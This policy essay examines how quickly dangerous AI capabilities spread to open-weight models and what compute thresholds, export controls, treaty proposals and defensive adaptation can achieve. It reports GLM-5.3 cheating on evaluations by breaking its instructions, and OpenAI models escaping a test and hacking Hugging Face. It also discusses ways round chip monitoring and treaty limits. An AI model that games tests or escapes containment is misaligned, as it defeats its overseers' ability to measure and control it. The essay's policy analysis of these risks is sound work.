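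The first premise, that a dangerous capability needs scarce inputs, could still hold here, with laboratory skill and data as the scarce inputs instead of compute. Genome databases are public, but good measurements of which changes make a virus more harmful are rare. A general model could supply some of the missing skill by running the design tool and explaining its output, so for a novice, the lag for general open-weight models still matters most.

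### Errors in the measured lags

How far open models lag depends heavily on the test, and popular tests probably make the lag look too short. In September 2026 Epoch AI tested models on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a task developers had little reason to train for. Open models were about seven months behind, compared with four months on Epoch's general index. This is only one unusual benchmark, but Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* similarly argues that open models keep up better on key benchmarks than on varied work as agents.

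A model can also cheat on a test, and its score then overstates what it could do against a real target. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests by the security company Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 carried out multistage attacks but, in separate evaluations, reached correct answers by breaking its instructions. Closed models cheat too, so the effect on the lag is unclear. Cloutier and colleagues point out a different problem, that old tests every good model has mastered don't show the leaders' further progress.

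Some errors make followers' models look less capable than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. A determined attacker could retrain a model for a dangerous task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in testing.

The largest error probably comes from models that leaders haven't released. Raschka's dates start when the public could use a closed model, but its developer had it earlier. Anthropic's best internal model in November had a pretraining loss of 0.225, compared with 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its best public one. At the company's recent rate of improvement, 0.043 a year, that difference is worth

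(0.237 − 0.225) ÷ 0.043 ≈ 0.28 years, or a little over three months

Adding this to K3.1 Pro's 64 days would give a lag of more than five months at release. Loss is a rough guide to ability, so the true figure could be quite different. The lag between public releases may be good enough for judging what outsiders can do, but it understates how far ahead the leaders are.

These lags don't measure how quickly the ability to train a strong model spreads. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Amazon made the five models in the first table, and all four can afford large training runs. The wait is short for everyone else only because such companies choose to publish their models. Without the Chinese models, the lag in general ability on 3 December would have been 177 days instead of 93, because the best remaining open model would have been Amazon's Ergo. A group that had to train its own model on one eight-chip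 server would wait about four years, at the central estimate of progress, to match what a 10²⁶ FLOP run can do today.

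## What governments and developers can do with the delay

The hacking ability that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 took five to seven months to reach anyone who could run a downloaded model. A government can try to lengthen such delays by controlling who trains large models or who gets chips, or it can use the extra time to prepare. These controls depend on guesses about how much compute a dangerous model takes, and Anthropic's disclosure in December made some of those guesses look too high.

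### Thresholds counted in FLOP

A compute threshold lets regulators examine only the models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, on the assumption that models trained with less are unlikely to be very dangerous. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model has to notify the European Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the weights. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in this category, and the Commission can add models below the threshold that do.

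American rules have mostly used a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above that threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same threshold. The law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, and puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. California, New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws focused on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

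Forecasters used to worry that a fixed compute threshold would catch too many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) found that a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, would catch only 14 to 16 new models a year. A small agency could handle that number more easily, but the moving threshold would miss a later developer that matched last year's dangerous capabilities with less compute.

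In 2026, strong models below the threshold were the more pressing problem. OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and California's AI safety law, SB 53, didn't cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law. After the hack, it asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

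Sam McCandlish of Anthropic blames the gap on relying solely on a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement, reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 with 10²⁶ as a starting point and since June has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

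David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would burden smaller developers and help rich ones. He said it was about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ FLOP used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than a tenth of that figure. The burden also looks smaller than Sacks suggests, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and Anthropic's proposal covers only large developers. DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretraining used 9.67 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold, though post-training may have taken the model's total over it.

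A tenfold cut in the threshold is worth

ln(10) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 1.3 years

if the compute needed for a given capability falls 6-fold a year, and 2.1 years if it falls 3-fold. Legislators would therefore have to lower the line again before long, or let an agency do it without a new law.

Other triggers also have problems. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea, but pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. Rules that apply when a company releases a model don't cover what it does with the model beforehand, and Lawfare warns that some of the most serious future risks may come from that internal use. One advantage of compute is that a developer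 knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Compute is better for choosing which models to test than for measuring how dangerous they are.

### What export controls can delay

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Washington think tank IFP estimates that, with no exports and no smuggling, America would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. The figure depends on whether one rates Nvidia's newer chips at 8-bit or 4-bit precision. IFP argues that selling China even the older Hopper chips, the H100's generation, would greatly reduce this lead. Huawei can't make enough chips for the Chinese market, so American chips would add to China's total. The sales wouldn't hold Huawei back either, because Beijing would keep requiring some buyers to use Chinese chips.

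If efficiency improved 6-fold a year, Chinese developers would be 1.7 to 2.2 years behind American ones if their largest training runs were 21 to 49 times smaller. But the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have recently been only about four months behind in general ability. A country's total computing power is a poor guide to the size of its largest run, because a developer can put many of its chips into a single model. Export controls probably limit Chinese companies' experiments and the number of customers they can serve more than they limit the largest runs.

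*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That is less than 1% of the 16 million H100-equivalents that may have been running worldwide at the end of 2025. But if all 140,000 were H100s in one place, they could carry out nearly five runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

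In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 18 months on these chips, while one of 10²⁵ would take less than two months. Smuggled chips usually go to many different buyers, so a single developer may get far fewer. Estimates of the total number smuggled are also rough, because they rely on the cases that investigators and journalists happen to find.

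To make smuggling harder, Barnett proposes that new chips should work only if they can securely verify their location. He would also discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could instead rent computing power from large data centres, so that the chips stay where a government can find them. Neither measure addresses the chips that companies have already sold.

Export controls can slow a rival state, but they can't stop a small group that needs eight chips and a downloaded model. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that as models spread, security depends less on whether adversaries can ever get compute and more on whether defenders have hardened their systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei opposes a pause in AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would keep export controls and combine them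 with laws that slow frontier development and with safety talks with China.

### Stopping dangerous training altogether

The most restrictive detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that anyone who built superhuman AI with present methods would probably cause a catastrophe. MIRI proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming more capable while letting people use today's systems. Its draft treaty sets these main limits.

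| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP in total | Banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed under monitoring |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a registered, monitored site |
| Research towards superintelligence, or that makes violations harder to detect | Banned |

The cluster limit is low enough to support the training cap. Sixteen H100s deliver about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year, so a cheat with one unmonitored cluster would need about five years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The separate cap on post-training matters because a follower can gain a dangerous skill without pretraining a new model, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3. Distillation could still evade these limits, because training a small model on a million of a stronger model's worked solutions takes about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below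 every limit in the table.

MIRI includes limits on research because a fixed cap wouldn't last long without them. If a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, better methods could bring it under a 10²⁴ cap in

ln(100) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 2.6 years

MIRI thinks the halt might have to last for decades. The same cap would hold for twenty years only if methods improved by no more than 26% a year, which compounds to about 100-fold. The slowest common estimate of current progress is 3-fold a year, an improvement of 200%. Governments could lower the cap as methods improved, but they would then have to find and monitor smaller and smaller clusters.

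Limits on research would be much harder to enforce than limits on data centres. Barnett suggests keeping track of leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. This would fail if the researchers moved to a country that refused to take part, and it would be much less useful once AI systems could do the research themselves. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Inspectors of AI research would have no equivalent of enriched uranium to look for.

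In the version published in 2026, MIRI concedes that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist. It believes that the limits would be enough if governments imposed them now, but that new capabilities or methods could make them less effective.

### How the option could disappear

Barnett's August 2026 paper is about what governments could lose by waiting. He lists fifteen developments that would make restraint harder and rates how easily governments could undo each one.

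| Could governments undo it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Yes | People learn to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody is willing to punish violations |
| With difficulty | Untracked chips spread; chip-making spreads; training across scattered sites improves; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more states |
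| Almost impossible | Methods keep getting more efficient; a new kind of AI appears; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; an AI that can survive by itself gets loose |

Some of these problems cause others. If states refuse inspections, for instance, governments can't check one another's research, so limits on research are more likely to fail. A state that expects a ban may hide chips beforehand, making the ban harder to enforce. States may also refuse to let inspectors into military data centres, even if nothing forbidden happens there. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent for overcoming this, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

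As a last resort, a government could switch off chips that nobody can monitor reliably and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. The country would then lose the use of its existing AI as well as the ability to train more, so monitoring that can tell training from inference would be very valuable.

Barnett doesn't think anyone can recognise the point of no return in advance, and so recommends cheap steps now: finding out where chips are, keeping chip-making concentrated, making developers report what their models can do, and exchanging information with China. These steps mostly protect against the developments in the middle row, and do little about better methods, which have continued to spread through published papers and stolen or distilled work. Restraint may therefore become harder even if governments keep good control of the chips.

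### Plan A and the December dispute

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offered a less restrictive plan in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* presents its scenario, Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) predicts that 98.5% of existing chips would be found. The governments would then move the chips to data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Companies would continue to train stronger models, up to a limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, the companies would stop when their models are about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those models to work on making superintelligence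 safe.

Plan A differs from MIRI's agreement mainly in its treatment of research. Developers would publish their methods, so outsiders could see what was dangerous and no company could gain much from a secret breakthrough. Regulators would steer progress towards larger training runs, which a hidden project can't copy. Alexander accepts that chips and methods would still improve until someone could train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware. He thinks an agreement between distrustful rivals would then be impossible, and he also expects the deal to break down eventually for political reasons. The plan is therefore meant to finish its work within a decade or two.

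Anthropic's disclosure led backslashN to ask whether the plan had already failed. If unmonitored clusters can soon train dangerous models, publishing every new method would help whoever runs them. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded more narrowly that hidden projects are easier than the plan's creators assumed and that the pause can't last as long.

Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If, as he guesses, Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods have cut the requirement to a third, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more.

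For hacking, the dangerous level may already be lower than that. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in the British tests, appears to share Kimi K3's base model, with its roughly 70 billion active weights. If Moonshot trained that base on 40 trillion tokens, which is only an assumption, pretraining took

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This leaves out post-training and whatever K3 learned from American models. Even so, an agreement with a threshold of 10²⁶ would probably have come too late to prevent this capability. That is weaker evidence about capabilities such as automating AI research, which may need more compute.

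The disclosure weakens Plan A's view of hidden projects less. The 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss would have come to 240,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for eight simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Plan A already assumes that a cheat could train large models. It expects the cheat to fall behind because it could run so few experiments, and calculates that the cheat would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The new figure doesn't change the cheat's share of the world's chips, but it does suggest that each chip can achieve more. If outsiders overestimated the compute for a frontier model fourfold, as Nesov's revision suggests, a small cluster could train one about nine months earlier at 6-fold progress a year, or fifteen months earlier at 3-fold.

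Politics may be a larger obstacle than chips or algorithms. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, the plan's creators gave it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. They expect the monitoring equipment to cost only a few billion dollars at first and to add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the plan is carried out.

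### Using the delay to build defences

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, shares the worry of those who want strict control of AI. She expects AI to make attacks on infrastructure or with new pathogens much easier, and believes that some people would attempt them. She wrote *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* in response to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner thinks this could work for a while but not indefinitely.

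Toner's argument depends on what a policy is meant to control. A policy to limit who leads in AI can focus on the largest clusters, which keep getting more expensive. But a policy to stop a novice from making smallpox has to control a fixed level of capability, and the cost of reaching that level falls every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium. Enforcement would become more intrusive and less effective.

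She would treat the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". Its length is roughly

buffer = time from a reliable forecast to the first model + lag before the capability spreads

Developers can lengthen the second part by delaying the release of model weights, which Toner supports. Testing models for early signs of a dangerous skill lengthens the first part. If hacking skills take six months to spread and someone forecasts them a year before they appear, defenders have eighteen months instead of six.

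Governments and developers could use the delay to train staff at power and water companies, put the newest models into defensive software, and plan how to recover from a large attack. For biology, Toner suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner and developing vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, also argue for adaptation. They expect that controlling which models exist and who gets them will become less practical as the number of developers grows, and note that such control blocks useful applications along with harmful ones.

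Attackers keep an advantage in some areas even when defenders have had a long warning. An attacker can choose a pathogen that existing vaccines don't cover, while a government has to prepare for all the likely ones. The first American authorisation of a Covid-19 vaccine came eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and that was exceptionally fast. Governments can stockpile masks and improve ventilation before they know the pathogen, but these measures only reduce infections. In computing, a browser company can send out a fix within days, but a hospital may keep using a vulnerable old machine for years because replacing it is expensive.

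The buffer can also disappear after people have started to rely on it. Toner worries that a new technique could suddenly make models that anyone can download much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 came close to this, because its gains were from further post-training of the same base as GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download.

Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short and that catastrophic attacks may happen anyway. She still prefers preparation, because she thinks permanent control would also fail and would do more harm to freedom. Her argument is strong for phishing or ordinary hacking, which defenders can absorb and learn from. It is weaker for an attack that could kill millions before anyone could learn from it. Even a year's delay in releasing the weights could be very valuable against such an attack, provided that governments used the year to prepare. Toner also says that her case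 for adaptation doesn't apply to AI systems that escape human control, since people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

### What it costs to keep AI in few hands

If governments managed to keep strong AI with a few developers, fewer people could misuse it. But those developers could still have accidents. In the attack on Hugging Face, models from OpenAI, one of the best-funded developers in the world, got out of the company's own test.

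The number of developers is only part of the risk. If each of n developers has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total risk is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If fifty developers each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%. It is the same for five developers at 1% each. These numbers are invented, but they show how a race could cancel the benefit of having fewer developers. Five companies that skip tests to stay ahead of one another could be as dangerous as fifty careful ones. Controls that reduce the number of developers therefore need to come with measures that slow the remaining ones. Amodei's proposed legislation includes required risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators who work inside the company, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

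Concentration also gives a few companies or governments more power over everyone else. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises this objection to Plan A, which expects the whole economy to run on AI. The essay warns that governments with access to the data centres could then read almost everything. Plan A would reserve 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumers whose text is not stored, and allow up to 100 billion without that protection. The essay also objects that the two governments would have no agreed way to settle disputes except bargaining and threats, although each could cripple the other's computing.

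One of the plan's creators replied that surveillance would be worse under nearly all the alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about how they used it. He added that the plan would still work if it allowed far more private use and dropped its ban on new open-weight models. A commenter doubted that this would help, because whoever carries out such a plan can always choose a version that keeps more power for themselves, and the people left out may be unable to stop them.

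The best argument for wide access is that it helps prevent concentrated power. People who fear the misuse of AI by criminals should also fear its misuse by a government or a company with no rivals, and a government is much harder to hold to account. Published weights let small companies, poorer countries and independent researchers use and examine AI without anyone's permission. The Centre for Future Generations accepts that open-weight models help prevent concentrated power, but adds that they require strong defences against misuse.

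Defenders of tight control have a good argument that a government can loosen restrictions later but can't recall a model's weights once they are released. This is most convincing for models that could help kill large numbers of people. It is less convincing as a reason to let a few companies keep the benefits of AI to themselves, since a group that gains enough power may never give it up either.

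The two sides disagree less about using a model than about holding its weights. A developer can sell access to a strong model, watch for misuse and close an account, though it also learns what its customers are doing. The critic of Plan A, for example, likes its proposal to limit how far a company's internal models can get ahead of its public ones. That would reduce insiders' advantage without publishing any weights, but it would also give competitors a stronger model to distil.
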